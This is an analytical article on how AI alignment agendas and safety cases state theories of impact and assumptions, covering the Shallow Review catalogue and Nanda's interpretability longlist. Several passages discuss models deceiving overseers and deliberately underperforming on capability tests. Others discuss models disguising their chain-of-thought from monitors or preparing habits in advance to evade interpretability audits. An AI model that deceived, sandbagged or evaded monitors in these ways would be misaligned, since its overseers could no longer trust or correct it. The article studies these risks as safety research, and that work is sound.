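# Theories of impact and explicit assumption lists in AI alignment agendas and safety cases

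## What a theory of impact is and what an assumption list does

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems pursue the goals that people intend, and to keep people in control of systems that do not. Much of it concerns severe failures, such as a system that deceives its overseers or that nobody can correct or switch off. Most of this work is aimed at systems more capable than any that exist today, which makes its benefit hard to see. A vaccine trial compares people who received the vaccine with people who did not, but no such comparison is possible for a catastrophe that has yet to happen. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the discussion of AI safety as largely anticipatory, because people infer how severe a harm would be rather than observe it. Researchers can measure how a method performs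 on current models, but they have to infer that it will make the future safer, and nobody else can check that inference unless someone writes it down.

### Theories of impact

A theory of impact is a stated chain of steps from a piece of research to the good it is meant to do. For example, an interpretability researcher, who tries to understand what happens inside neural networks, might write that a tool for reading a model's internal states will reveal deception, that AI companies will run the tool before releasing a model, and that they will hold back a model that fails. Authors write such chains for single projects and for research agendas, which are lines of work with shared methods or aims that usually span several papers and people. Other fields call this a "theory of change".

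Effective Thesis' *Theory of Change for High Impact Research*, a guide for students choosing a thesis topic, divides a theory of change into the final goal, the outcomes needed to reach it, the research outputs, and the assumptions behind each step. The guide's main question is who would have to act differently for the goal to be reached. Its weakest example is a thesis on interpretability whose only rationale is that AI safety matters. In a better one, the student compares safety protocols for releasing AI models and works with a named company that could adopt the results. The version the guide rates highest adds that the company may ignore the advice, in which case the student will still have gained skills and contacts. This addition is honest, but it makes the theory less useful for choosing a topic, because almost any thesis builds skills and contacts.

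The practice of stating a theory of impact and listing its assumptions comes from programme evaluation, the study of whether social programmes work. In the early 1990s, American foundations were funding schemes to improve whole neighbourhoods. The usual evaluations measured outcomes such as school attendance or unemployment, but didn't show why a scheme had succeeded or failed. In *Nothing as Practical as Good Theory* (1995), Carol Weiss proposed that evaluators start from the theory of change behind each scheme, set out every assumption in as much detail as they can, and collect data on each one to find which ones fail.

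Weiss's example is a job-training programme for disadvantaged young people. Weiss breaks the idea that teaching skills leads to employment into fifteen steps. Young people must hear of the training, sign up and keep attending. The trainers must teach well, the trainees must absorb both the skills and the habits of work, jobs with adequate pay must exist nearby, employers must hire the trainees, and the trainees must stay. Any step can fail, and Weiss uses this to explain why such programmes achieve so little. In the best cases, employment is perhaps 5 to 10 percent higher among participants than among other people. A San Diego programme that policy circles hailed as a great success had raised employment by about 6 percent after two years, and part of that gain later faded. To illustrate with made-up numbers, if each of the fifteen steps had a 90 percent chance of succeeding once the earlier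 ones had, a trainee would get through all of them about one time in five.

Weiss also compares the programme's theory with rival theories. Young people may be out of work because the local economy has few entry-level jobs, in which case even excellent training changes little. An evaluator who only counts jobs at the end cannot tell whether the training was bad or the programme was wrong about why young people were unemployed.

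Weiss also expected that writing the theory down would help practitioners before any data came in. They usually work from intuition and experience, and colleagues on the same programme may hold theories that cancel each other out. When asked to write their theory down, they begin to notice its leaps of faith, and some told Weiss that this was as valuable as the evaluation. Weiss promised little, since few large evaluations of this type existed in 1995. Birckmayer and Weiss (2000), in *Theory-Based Evaluation in Practice*, later reviewed six published evaluations and found that the evaluators did not always connect their data to the programme's theory, though the method did expose unnecessary programme components in at least one case. Rogers (2007), in *Theory-Based Evaluation*, found that program theory had become commonplace but that evaluators often used it simplistically. Some funders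 and conferences have since required researchers to write impact statements too.

### Assumptions and conditions of success

An assumption is a statement about the world that a plan or argument relies on without proving it. Military planners worked out much of the vocabulary for handling assumptions. Dewar, Builder and colleagues wrote *Assumption-Based Planning* (1993) for the US Army at RAND, an American policy research institute. The Cold War had just ended, and planners could no longer safely extrapolate from current trends. They call an assumption important if its negation would significantly change an organisation's plans. They add that organisations rarely write all such assumptions down, so an analyst has to work them out from documents and interviews.

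Dewar later replaced "important" with "load-bearing". A load-bearing assumption is one that, if false, would make the plan or argument fail. Dewar's book *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002) distinguishes this from vulnerability, the chance that events will overturn the assumption, and illustrates both with a plan for a romantic dinner. The plan always depends on the guest being free that evening, so that assumption is load-bearing. It is vulnerable if the dinner is a first date and fairly solid if it is for a spouse's birthday. The dangerous assumption is one the planner never thinks to list, such as that the guest likes seafood. Once it is listed, the planner can check it by asking the guest.

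Dewar wants a list of load-bearing, vulnerable assumptions to produce signposts, shaping actions, and hedging actions. Signposts are events that show an assumption is failing, shaping actions make it more likely to hold, and hedging actions prepare for its failure. Suppose a research team is building a lie detector for AI models and assumes that AI companies will use it. A company's refusal to run a trial would be a signpost. Designing the tool with AI companies' engineers would be a shaping action, and developing a version that outside auditors could run without the companies' help would be a hedging action.

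An assumption list doesn't work if its assumptions are too vague to be proved wrong. *Peeling back the layers of the onion* (Vogel, 2012) reports on discussions among people who plan international aid. Planners in that field are expected to fill in an assumptions column in a standard planning table called the log-frame. A typical entry is that decision-makers are willing to use scientific evidence. Vogel finds that such entries end up as caveats that protect planners if the project disappoints but don't help anyone run it. The remedy is to keep asking why, and then to check the most critical or least understood assumptions against outside evidence. The equivalent entry in alignment research would be "developers will adopt good safety tools". A usable version would specify the developer, the decision, and how much extra computing the developer would accept.

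A condition of success is something that, according to an agenda, must hold or be achieved for its research to matter. Some conditions are assumptions about the world, such as that future AI systems will still be neural networks. Others are work the team can do itself. For example, if a lie detector is useful only when it takes little enough compute to run on every answer a model gives, the team can work on making it that efficient. Readers need to be able to tell the two kinds apart because a team can plan its own work but can only watch whether its assumptions about the world hold.

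### Safety cases and their notations

Safety engineers have their own tradition of writing assumptions down, in safety cases. A safety case is a step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) links its spread to accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, after which compliance with design rules no longer seemed enough to show that a plant or a railway was safe. Typically the developer writes the case, someone else reviews it, and a regulator or a company board then decides. The reviewer presumes the system is unsafe until the argument shows otherwise. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that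 safety cases work, although practitioners mostly think they do.

A theory of impact is an argument that some research will do good, and a safety case is an argument that a particular system will not do unacceptable harm. In both, the conclusion depends on a series of linked claims.

AI companies have adopted the idea of a safety case but do not yet meet its standard. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier training run with reinforcement learning continues, and described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". A risk report, in which a developer publicly argues how much risk its current models pose, is similar to a safety case but less strict.

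For a system that does not exist yet, developers and researchers can only write a safety case sketch, which outlines a case that could be made in future and marks the missing evidence. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, began a programme of such sketches in 2024 and has since published one for debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other. AISI acknowledged that anyone who now writes a safety case for a much more capable model has to make assumptions about the results of experiments that nobody has run.

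Engineers usually lay out a safety case in one of two notations. The simpler is Claims, Arguments, Evidence. As Lee and colleagues define the terms, a claim is a true-or-false statement about the system, such as that a model cannot carry out a certain cyberattack. Evidence is an artefact that establishes facts, such as a set of test results. The argument is the rule that connects the two, explaining why these test results support that claim. Assumptions enter through the argument, which can start from what the author knows or merely assumes.

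Buhl and colleagues treat assumptions as part of a safety case's scope, which sets the conditions under which the case holds. In their illustration, a developer argues that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe. The developer allows for one year of expected improvement from better prompting and supporting software, and for additional training up to a set amount. Once the model passes either limit, the case no longer applies and the developer must write a new one.

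The other notation is Goal Structuring Notation, a diagram format that researchers at the University of York began developing in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021) uses rectangles for goals, which are the claims; parallelograms for strategies, which explain how smaller goals add up to a larger one; and circles for solutions, which point to evidence. An oval marked with the letter A is an assumption, which the standard defines as "an intentionally unsubstantiated statement". A hollow diamond under a goal instead means that the author has not yet developed the argument for it.

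In the standard's own example, an engineer argues that a system is safe because the design eliminates every hazard, and attaches an oval stating the assumption that the engineers have identified all credible hazards. Below that point the diagram may branch into dozens of hazards, each with excellent evidence, but if the team overlooked one, the conclusion is wrong however good that evidence is. The standard therefore applies an assumption to the whole argument beneath it, whereas a justification (an oval marked J) applies only where the author has drawn it. Real safety cases depend on assumptions just as heavily. In the British military's *Tornado Safety Case Report* (2004), the example that introduces the notation is an argument that a subsystem's design is appropriate, and it relies on the assumption that the specification is correct.

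An author can also treat an assumption as a claim that needs evidence, instead of leaving it in its oval. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, ask AI developers to justify their assumptions about deployment before they argue anything about how a model behaves. Two of their examples are that nobody can steal the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and that companies allowed to retrain it will keep to the terms of service. A reviewer can also raise a defeater, a specific reason to doubt a step in the case, and the 2021 standard added ways to draw these counter-arguments in the diagram.

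The notation cannot make an argument true, as the Safety-Critical Systems Club itself points out. It shows a reader where to push.

### A worked example: the lie detector

Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers may also assign a probability to each node of the diagram and combine these into an overall estimate of risk. The same can be done with a theory of impact. The following example returns to the lie detector, a tool that reads a model's internal states and flags answers the model represents as false. All the numbers are invented.

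The detector prevents harm by this route only if four things happen. It must work on frontier models, the most capable ones of the day (0.6). A developer must adopt it (0.5). It must catch a case that the developer's other checks miss (0.2), and someone must act on the warning (0.7). Each probability is conditional on the steps before it, so 0.5 is the chance of adoption given that the detector works. The chance of the whole chain is the product:

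0.6 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.042

That is about one chance in 24. The more useful result is how the product responds to each step.

| Step | Probability given earlier steps | Product if this step were certain | Product if this step rose by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works on frontier models | 0.6 | 0.070 | 0.049 |
| A developer adopts it | 0.5 | 0.084 | 0.050 |
| Catches a case other checks miss | 0.2 | 0.210 | 0.063 |
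| Someone acts on the warning | 0.7 | 0.060 | 0.048 |

The third step has by far the most room for improvement. A perfect detector would raise the total from 0.042 to only 0.07, while a detector certain to catch something the other checks miss would raise it to 0.21. A team with an accuracy benchmark will naturally spend its years on accuracy, even though improving it can add little to the total.

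A test of the third premise would measure how many lies the detector catches that existing checks miss. The team collects 500 answers in which it knows a model lied, because it set up the situation. It first runs the existing checks, such as having a second model read the first one's written reasoning. Say these catch 400 of the lies. The team then runs the detector and counts how many of the remaining 100 it catches. One detector might catch 380 of the 500 lies but only 5 of the 100 that the checks missed. Another might catch only 60 of the 500, including 40 of those 100. If both have the same rate of false alarms on honest answers, the second is much more useful, but a leaderboard based on overall accuracy would rank it far below the first.

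This is a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that researchers use to track progress towards a goal they cannot yet test directly. It depends on its own assumption that lies staged in an experiment resemble the lies a more capable model would tell of its own accord. A good result would justify raising the 0.2, but not replacing it with the 0.4 that the second detector scored.

The arithmetic misleads in some predictable ways. The steps can interact. If the detector's most valuable warnings are those that no other check confirms, people may hesitate to act on them. If the third number rises to 0.3 but the fourth falls to 0.5, the total rises only from 0.042 to 0.045. Splitting a step can also lower the total without any new evidence. An author who divides adoption into "a company tries it" and "the company keeps it", and assigns 0.5 to each, halves the total. And 0.042 covers only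 one route, so it omits other benefits the research might have, such as helping developers train models that lie less. The product is a poor forecast, but the calculation is useful for comparing the steps. The third would still have the most room for improvement if every number were off by a tenth.

### Four questions

Four questions help in judging any document of this sort, from a paragraph in a grant application to a full safety case.

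Some papers state a complete chain of steps with its assumptions, while others state only that the topic is important. The omissions matter as much as the text. For example, a theory of impact for the lie detector that ended at "works on frontier models" would leave out the three steps that lie outside the laboratory.

A theory of impact can affect the choice of project only if it is written before that choice. A post hoc theory of impact, written after the research was chosen for other reasons, may still show that a project should change course or stop. Dewar's method is deliberately applied late, since it starts from an existing plan. Safety engineers are stricter about timing. Feakins and colleagues object that AI researchers mostly treat the safety case as something to write once a model is finished, whereas engineers in aerospace or nuclear power start the case alongside the design and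 use it to shape the design. A case that only confirms a finished product risks becoming what engineers call "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that approves what is going to happen anyway.

A good assumption list lets a reader find out if the authors were wrong. It must include the assumptions the argument depends on, stated specifically enough that they could turn out to be false. Ideally, the authors also indicate which assumptions are the least certain and what evidence would count against them. One assumption with a date or a threshold is more useful than twenty caveats of the kind Vogel describes.

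The hardest question to answer about an assumption list is what changed because of it, and the records are thin even in fields with decades of practice. Dewar describes one clear success. In 1987 an analysis of proposed US military doctrine brought out an unstated assumption that the country would keep its lead in long-range weapons, and its writers revised the doctrine to address that lead explicitly. In a less successful case, a manufacturing company's head of planning accepted late in 2000 that the company's plans assumed continued economic growth and agreed to think about a downturn, but the market fell before the company had properly done so. Even the successful case had no control group, and Dewar and colleagues acknowledge that following a single plan over time cannot prove the worth of a planning method unless a competing plan runs alongside it. Without that comparison, the best evidence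 is usually a dated record of what people intended to do before they examined the assumption and what they did afterwards.

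## How many research agendas state a theory of impact

Nearly every AI alignment research agenda has a published theory of impact, but outside reviewers seem to have written most of them. The evidence comes from the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, a yearly catalogue and the closest thing the field has to a census. The reviewers published editions in 2023, 2024 and 2025, the last as a project of the research firm Arb Research, and most entries have a "theory of change" field.

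### How the reviewers compile the catalogue

For its *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), Arb Research collected every preprint whose title or abstract mentioned "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability". It added all the papers of about 120 safety researchers and every AI post on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two websites where much alignment work first appears. A language model sorted the links first, then the reviewers went through them by hand and kept about 700 of more than 2,000. The finished review has about 800 links, compared with roughly 300 in 2024 and 200 in 2023.

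The reviewers call their work shallow because they are not specialists in most of these areas and spent only about two hours on each entry. They spent about one hour per entry on *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024). A researcher who commented on the first edition, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety* (2023), had written opinions of other people's agendas about three times, spending roughly 100 hours on each. At that rate, the 2025 edition would have taken one person more than three and a half years of full-time work. To catch mistakes, the team showed a draft to ten friends and then asked 50 technical researchers to check the parts they knew best.

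Besides a summary and a theory of change, an entry can give critiques, funders, staff numbers and recent papers. Two more fields record the reviewers' own judgement. The first is the target case, which is how hard a version of the alignment problem the agenda is meant for. In the optimistic case, a model's written reasoning faithfully shows what it is doing, while in the worst case, AI systems seek power and can deceive people without practice. The second field lists the problems the agenda might solve if it succeeded. The website's *Orthodox Problems* page (2025) lists 24 agendas that could help with the fragility of human values, the worry that a small error in specifying them could be catastrophic. Only six could help with corrigibility, an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off.

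The reviewers describe these judgements as best guesses, and the researchers whose work they classify sometimes disagree. Alex Altair, whose small theory group had an entry in the 2024 edition, commented that the group's target case was "definitely not worst-case" and that the reviewers had listed a problem it was not trying to solve. The reviewers changed the entry. In 2025 they folded the group into a broader agenda, agent foundations, whose target case is again listed as worst-case in the table on their website, Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety.

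That table has no column for theories of change, so a reader has to open each entry or use the full post. The reviewers have discussed updating the catalogue in real time instead of once a year, but the website still has the 2025 edition.

### Who wrote the theories

The 2025 edition covers 74 agendas, leaving aside its entries on AI companies.

| Theory of change in the 2025 edition | Agendas |
|---|---|
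| Own text, with no quotation from the agenda's researchers | 64 |
| Own text that appears to quote the agenda's researchers | 3 |
| One text that several agendas share | 6 |
| No text | 1 |

Of the 74 agendas, 73 have some theory of impact, and 67 have one of their own. Three of the 67 include quotations: debate, Steve Byrnes's research on brain-like AI, and "aligning to context", which aims to fit AI into existing human practices and institutions. The other 64 may well include paraphrases of the researchers' own writing. Several people who commented on the draft also lead agendas in it, so they had a chance to object. But the reviewers rarely indicate where a theory came from, and the wording suggests that a few people wrote them. About a third of the 67 follow the same pattern, in which doing the research brings the benefit. For instance, the entry on data filtering begins, "By curating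 the pretraining data, we can prevent the model from learning dangerous capabilities".

Some of the researchers may not have had a theory of impact. The 2024 edition has an entry on Andrew Saxe and colleagues, who study how neural networks learn, partly for insights into biology. The reviewers' theory is that the group does this research and then "someone else uses this work to do something safety related". That candidly describes how basic science can help, but it is unlikely to be why the group chose its projects.

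An empty field is also weak evidence that an agenda lacks a theory of impact. The only agenda with no theory listed in 2025 is AI control, which looks for ways to get useful work out of AI systems even if they are trying to subvert their overseers. In both earlier editions, the reviewers gave its theory as preventing high-stakes failures by automating the risk assessment of plans for testing and deploying models. Red-teaming, in which researchers attack models to find their weaknesses, had no theory listed in 2023 or 2024 but had one in 2025. Both changes came from the reviewers editing the entries, not from researchers losing or finding a purpose.

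The catalogue includes a theory of impact written by the agenda's own researchers for about three of 74 agendas, but the true number is certainly higher. Byrnes publishes a yearly account of research plans, AISI's alignment team has a research agenda that includes a self-critique, and interpretability researchers have published long lists of reasons for their work. The reviewers link to some of these documents without quoting them.

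The count is more direct for AI companies, because the reviewers looked for a public alignment agenda at each one. Of the five companies with full entries in late 2025, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had published agendas. OpenAI had none, though the reviewers pointed to one researcher's personal views. They listed only risk management frameworks for xAI and Meta.

*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with people in the field, held from March 2023 to February 2024. The interviewer asked which research direction would most reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster), what that direction's theory of change was, and whether it could backfire. The answers don't show how many agendas state a theory of impact either. People described the direction they thought best, which was not necessarily their own, and they may not have worked out its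 theory of change before choosing a project.

### What the theories leave out

Most of the 67 individual theories are one to three sentences long, and they tend to leave out what must happen after the research succeeds. The entry on lie detectors is typical. It covers using a working detector to flag suspicious behaviour, train models to deceive less, and catch models that deliberately underperform on capability tests. It doesn't address whether anyone would adopt the detector, whether it would catch lies that other checks miss, or whether anyone would act on its warnings.

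Few entries identify anyone outside the research team who would have to act. One exception is capability evaluation, which tests what models can do. Its theory is that the tests will keep frontier developers and regulators informed about which security measures they already need, "and hopefully they extrapolate". In another, researchers would build AI tools for explaining AI systems, release them publicly, and then "get invited to improve lab processes". Either step could easily fail, but the entries state both explicitly.

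Explicit assumptions are also scarce. One of the best examples of a stated assumption concerns chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other AI systems read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Arb Research notes that this works only if the reasoning reflects what the model is doing and training does not teach the model to disguise it. Researchers can test this assumption, and at least two of the four critiques in the entry challenge it: *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* and *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*.

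The entry on guaranteed-safe AI includes a condition of success. In this agenda, an AI system has to show that its outputs meet a formal safety specification. The reviewers note that the agenda requires a solution to the problem of ontology (roughly, how to match the terms in a formal model to the things people care about), but not a way to extract a model's hidden knowledge. The entry on debate describes three things the research should deliver and calls them "necessary but probably not sufficient" for safe advanced AI.

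The learning-theoretic agenda, a mathematical programme that Vanessa Kosoy works on, is at the other extreme. Its whole theory of impact is "Fix formal epistemology to work out how to avoid deep training problems". Kosoy commented on the draft, so the line may be a fair summary, but an outsider could not tell from it what result would count against the agenda.

### One text for six agendas

The six agendas that share a theory all use or adjust today's models in fairly ordinary ways. They include steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it runs, and inoculation prompting, a training technique. The shared text begins "LLMs don't seem very dangerous and might scale to AGI", meaning that large language models could develop into artificial general intelligence. About ten more assumptions follow, including that alignment is easier to achieve than the relevant capabilities, that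 training does not produce models with goals of their own, that deceiving people without practice is hard, and that tuning a model towards what people want also moves it away from what they don't want.

Most of this text was already in the 2023 edition, where the reviewers put it under the heading "Imputed assumptions" in an entry on standard methods for adjusting a model's behaviour after its initial training. In a separate line they gave a "steelman", the best case they could make for the work, which was that developers can see some of the ways in which a model over-optimises and correct for them, and that this might reduce the risk of it learning the wrong goals. In the 2024 edition they moved the assumptions under "Theory of change (imputed)", dropped the steelman and called the whole area a "non-agenda". By 2025 they had changed the heading to "General theory of change", without the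 word "imputed", and put the text in quotation marks.

The website gives even less indication of who wrote the text. Its page on steering, *Inference-time* (2025), has the text in quotation marks under "Theory of Change", and its page on *Inoculation prompting* (2025) has the same words without quotation marks. The reviewers had written most of it two years earlier to state the assumptions they thought were behind a much broader set of methods, but a reader of either page would reasonably think that researchers were describing their own work.

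The shared text also fits inoculation prompting poorly. Researchers who work on this technique worry that a model that misbehaves mildly during training will become more inclined to misbehave generally. They therefore ask for the mild misbehaviour in the training prompt, which makes the model less likely to misbehave when it isn't asked to. The technique is useful only if training can teach a model unintended behaviour. The shared text assumes nearly the opposite, that tuning for good behaviour is enough to prevent bad behaviour.

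It is still the fullest assumption list in the catalogue, and several of its assumptions could turn out to be false. But it doesn't connect them to a safer outcome, so it is hardly a theory of impact. The steelman that the reviewers dropped after 2023 was closer to one.

### Errors and corrections

Soon after the 2025 edition appeared, the company AE Studio reported errors in its own entry. Three of the company's research outputs had working links but were listed under titles that did not exist. The entry also listed a critique, *The 'Alignment Bonus' is a Dangerous Mirage*, that did not seem to exist and had an obvious placeholder for a web address. AE Studio concluded that a language model had made these up and that reviewers had missed the mistakes, but it did not know how many other entries had the same problem. The reviewers corrected the titles and left the critiques field empty.

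The reviewers had said they used language models for one simple task at a time, such as extracting details from papers, and watched the results closely. In reply to a reader's question, they added that they had written the review entirely themselves. Their checks clearly failed in this entry and in at least one other. The list of eight papers on synthetic data credits a paper on inoculation prompting to Said Boulite and colleagues, although the review's entry on inoculation prompting correctly credits it to Nevan Wichers and colleagues. The same list gives Haotian Jiang as first author of a paper on unsupervised elicitation that the reviewers elsewhere attribute to Jiaxin Wen.

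Anyone can find mistakes like these by following a link. A wrong theory of impact is much harder to spot, because only someone who knows the agenda well would notice, and that person might not have written down a better one. The count of 74 agendas and the record of which ones have text for a theory of impact are therefore much more reliable than the content of any single theory.

### Catalogues before 2023

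The best-known predecessor is an overview by Larsen and Lifland (2022), *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*. It covers the field mostly by organisation and summarises each group's problem, approach and size in a table. For the Truthful AI project, the problem was deception and the approach was to create standards and datasets for measuring whether models are truthful. Such a row links a project to a problem but doesn't explain how the datasets would lead to more honest AI systems. The title begins with "(My understanding of)" because the overview was one outside view, and according to a comment under it, the text had a fairly large edit after readers' feedback.

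Larsen and Lifland's list of earlier overviews includes another work from 2022, Nate Soares's *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*. As the title suggests, Soares asked whether a plan dealt with what Soares saw as the central difficulties, rather than whether researchers had stated one. That is a more useful test for someone choosing between agendas, though its results depend heavily on the critic's view of what is difficult. The Shallow Reviews mostly avoid such judgements and link to others' critiques. The 2025 reviewers found that technical critiques were "somewhat rare" and warned that they had probably missed many.

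These catalogues have also changed what they list. Larsen and Lifland mostly described organisations, whose leaders can correct a wrong description. In 2025 the Shallow Review made its agendas "less charisma-based and more about solution type", grouping papers by method across many teams. This describes the research better, but it also creates agendas such as "data attribution" that have no single author who could have stated a theory of impact.

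### What individual papers state

Nobody seems to have published a count of how many alignment papers state a theory of impact, a threat model (an account of how the harm would come about) or a list of assumptions. The closest figures come from *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026), which checked papers for five related practices.

Navaie preregistered a study, still in progress, of a random sample of at least 30 papers, with two people coding each one. The published results come from a pilot of ten papers that Navaie coded alone: four on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings; three on red-teaming and safety evaluation; two on interpretability; and one on robustness.

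| Practice | Papers out of 10 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reports worst-case or adversarial results | 4 | 17–69% |
| Meets the standard for transparency and disclosure | 1 | 2–40% |
| Cites independent verification of its central claim | 0 | 0–28% |
| Discusses limitations or remaining risk in substance | 9 | 60–98% |
| Meets the standard for complete reporting | 1 | 2–40% |

Navaie puts the most weight on the finding that none of the ten papers cites an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its main claim, and concludes that the practice cannot be common. The data support a weaker version of this conclusion. If a quarter of all alignment papers cited independent verification, a random sample of ten would still contain none about one time in eighteen. Finding none in a sample of 30 would be more convincing, since it would lower the top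 of the interval from 28 percent to about 11. The measure also misses most replications, because other teams usually replicate a result after the original paper is published. Some of the ten may have had their claims checked later.

The nine papers that discuss limitations passed a bar that Navaie describes as deliberately low, since the discussion only has to go beyond boilerplate. A separate audit of eight alignment papers set a higher bar. It used a three-point scale, with good agreement between coders (a kappa of 0.79, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). One item was a structured uncertainty register, a list of unknowns that the researchers quantify and update as evidence comes in. Scores on this item were near zero in every area of research.

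The two samples suggest that alignment researchers readily admit limitations in prose but seldom turn them into something a reader could track. This difference resembles that between Vogel's protective caveats and a usable assumption list. The samples, of ten and eight papers, are far too small to give a rate for the field.

Neither exercise measured theories of impact. A paper could pass or fail all five of Navaie's tests whether or not it explains how its results would make AI systems safer. The full study will use the same five tests. Adding a sixth test for theories of impact would take little extra work, since a coder would only have to record whether the paper names someone who could use the result and a decision it might change.

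## The nineteen reasons given for interpretability research

Outsiders wrote nearly all of the theories of impact in the Shallow Review, but interpretability researchers have also published their own. The best-known example is *A longlist of theories of impact for interpretability* (2022) by Neel Nanda, who in early 2022 worked at Anthropic on mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internals to work out which algorithms it has learned. The post, which took one to three hours to write, lists 19 arguments for this work that were already in circulation. Several came from Evan Hubinger's earlier account of the views of Chris Olah, a pioneer of the field.

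### The list and its ratings

A small discussion group that Nanda ran rated each reason out of ten. In order of preference, the reasons were:

| Rank | How interpretability might reduce the risk |
|---|---|
| 1 | Speeds up other alignment research by showing why a model misbehaves |
| 2 | Lets developers audit a model for deception |
| 3 | Lets developers audit a finished model for any misalignment before they deploy it |
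| 4 | Provides evidence for or against predicted dangers |
| 5 | Checks each step when AI systems help to train stronger ones |
| 6 | Reveals misalignment early in training, before a model can hide it |
| 7 | Helps to predict what future systems will be like |
| 8 | Lets people reward models for doing the right thing for the right reasons |
| 9 | Gives trustworthy AI systems the tools to interpret more powerful ones |
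| 10 | Lets developers stop bad training runs early and so make more attempts |
| 11 | Helps to forecast sudden jumps in capability |
| 12 | Creates a norm that companies interpret a system before deploying it |
| 13 | Provides tools that developers can build into the training objective |
| 14 | Gives machine learning researchers a better grasp of how models fail |
| 15 | Must surely help somehow, since it explains systems nobody understands |
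| 16 | Makes it obvious how little anyone understands today's models |
| 17 | Lets people learn a model's methods and use them without deploying it |
| 18 | Gives regulators a way to audit models |
| 19 | Lets rival developers inspect each other's systems and so cooperate |

The post now has a twentieth reason, credited to Tao Lin, which the group did not rate.

Eighteen of the nineteen reasons fall roughly into four categories. Five concern gaining knowledge, such as early evidence about whether a predicted danger is real. Four involve checking models for misalignment, four involve improving training or oversight, and five depend on people outside the research team, such as regulators and rival companies. The group ranked the remaining reason fifteenth. Nanda phrased it as a question about whether anyone needs a theory of impact for understanding black-box systems.

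All five reasons that depend on outsiders ranked in the bottom eight. The low ranking may be fair, since regulators can act without waiting for interpretability. It may also reflect who voted, because people who study neural networks know more about networks than about regulators. The highest-ranked reasons also depend on outsiders, though less visibly. For example, an audit prevents harm only if the company holds back a model that fails.

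Nanda called the ratings off the cuff and asked readers not to hold anyone to them. One reader who later went through the list was much keener on cooperation between developers, which the group had put last.

### The dispute over auditing

Auditing a finished model was the most controversial of the highly rated reasons. Nanda favoured it and distrusted building interpretability tools into training. Training changes a model in whatever way improves its score. If the score depends on what a tool detects, training may produce an honest model, or one whose deception the tool can no longer detect. If developers use the tool only after training, the model has not been trained to evade it. Nanda compared such a model to a person who would have no idea how to hide a deceptive thought from mind-reading aliens.

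Others in the group thought the reverse. They argued that a model expecting an audit might prepare habits in advance and then follow them without any deceptive thought during the audit. A sophisticated deceiver might also fool a tool used in training, but the model would have to be an unsophisticated deceiver first, and the tool would catch it at that stage. Even so, the group rated the use of tools in the training objective thirteenth.

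Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, also preferred to use the tools in training, but for a different reason. Shah argued that a model that passes an audit would have been safe without one, while a model that fails gets shelved and a less careful developer builds something similar. An audit therefore helps mainly by changing what everyone else does. If a model would have been deceptive, a tool used in training only has to remove the deception, whereas an audit helps only if people were still unsure about the danger, the audit produced evidence that convinced most of them, and the extra time made the difference.

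Shah added that the probabilities of the conditions matter as well as their number. As an invented example, if each of the three conditions has a 50 percent chance given the ones before it, the audit succeeds one time in eight. Using the tool in training is better if it removes deception more often than that, and worse if Nanda is right that training tends to break the tool. Much of the dispute therefore depends on how well a tool still works after developers have trained against it, which researchers can at least study on current models.

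The argument also depends on another developer being close behind. One commenter suggested that a company with a long lead could try again, or that all the major developers might use the same tools. Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, thought a second attempt would help only if the company understood its first mistake, because the results of training runs are not independent. A year later Shah decided that the original comment had understated the value of auditing. If a company is known for thorough audits, its rivals may worry less about what it will release and feel less need to race.

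Nanda's two-sentence entry on auditing includes none of these conditions. Shah set them out in only a few paragraphs. The weakest concern governments and competitors, which an interpretability team cannot control.

### Reasons that come after the choice

The longlist gives reasons for work that was already under way. Interpretability was an active field by 2022, and Nanda already worked in it. Nanda was open about this and presented the list as a first step towards clearer thinking about arguments heard from other people.

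Post hoc theories of impact arise easily because people often enter a field whose problems appeal to them or suit their skills, and are asked only later what the work is for. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), Charbel-Raphaël Segerie describes having a background in mathematics and machine learning, wondering how to use it, and taking up interpretability without asking many questions. When a listener asked what the point was after Segerie gave a talk on the subject, Segerie had no good answer. The moderator who featured Nanda's list on the Alignment Forum had long felt that interpretability should help somehow, but had found it surprisingly hard to explain how.

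Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) found that people readily explain choices they did not make. In an experiment on what they called choice blindness, they showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials they used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked participants why they had chosen it. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. Some justified their choice by a detail that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. The experiment shows that a fluent explanation is weak evidence of what led to a decision, although choosing between two photographs is very different from choosing a career.

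In 1998 the psychologist Norbert Kerr named a related problem in science HARKing, short for hypothesising after the results are known. A researcher finds a pattern in the data, thinks of a hypothesis that fits, and writes the paper as if the hypothesis had come first. Readers then wrongly believe that the data tested the hypothesis. The hypothesis may still be correct, but someone has to test it on new data. The equivalent in alignment would be a grant application that presents a theory of impact as the reason for choosing the project, when the applicant thought of it afterwards.

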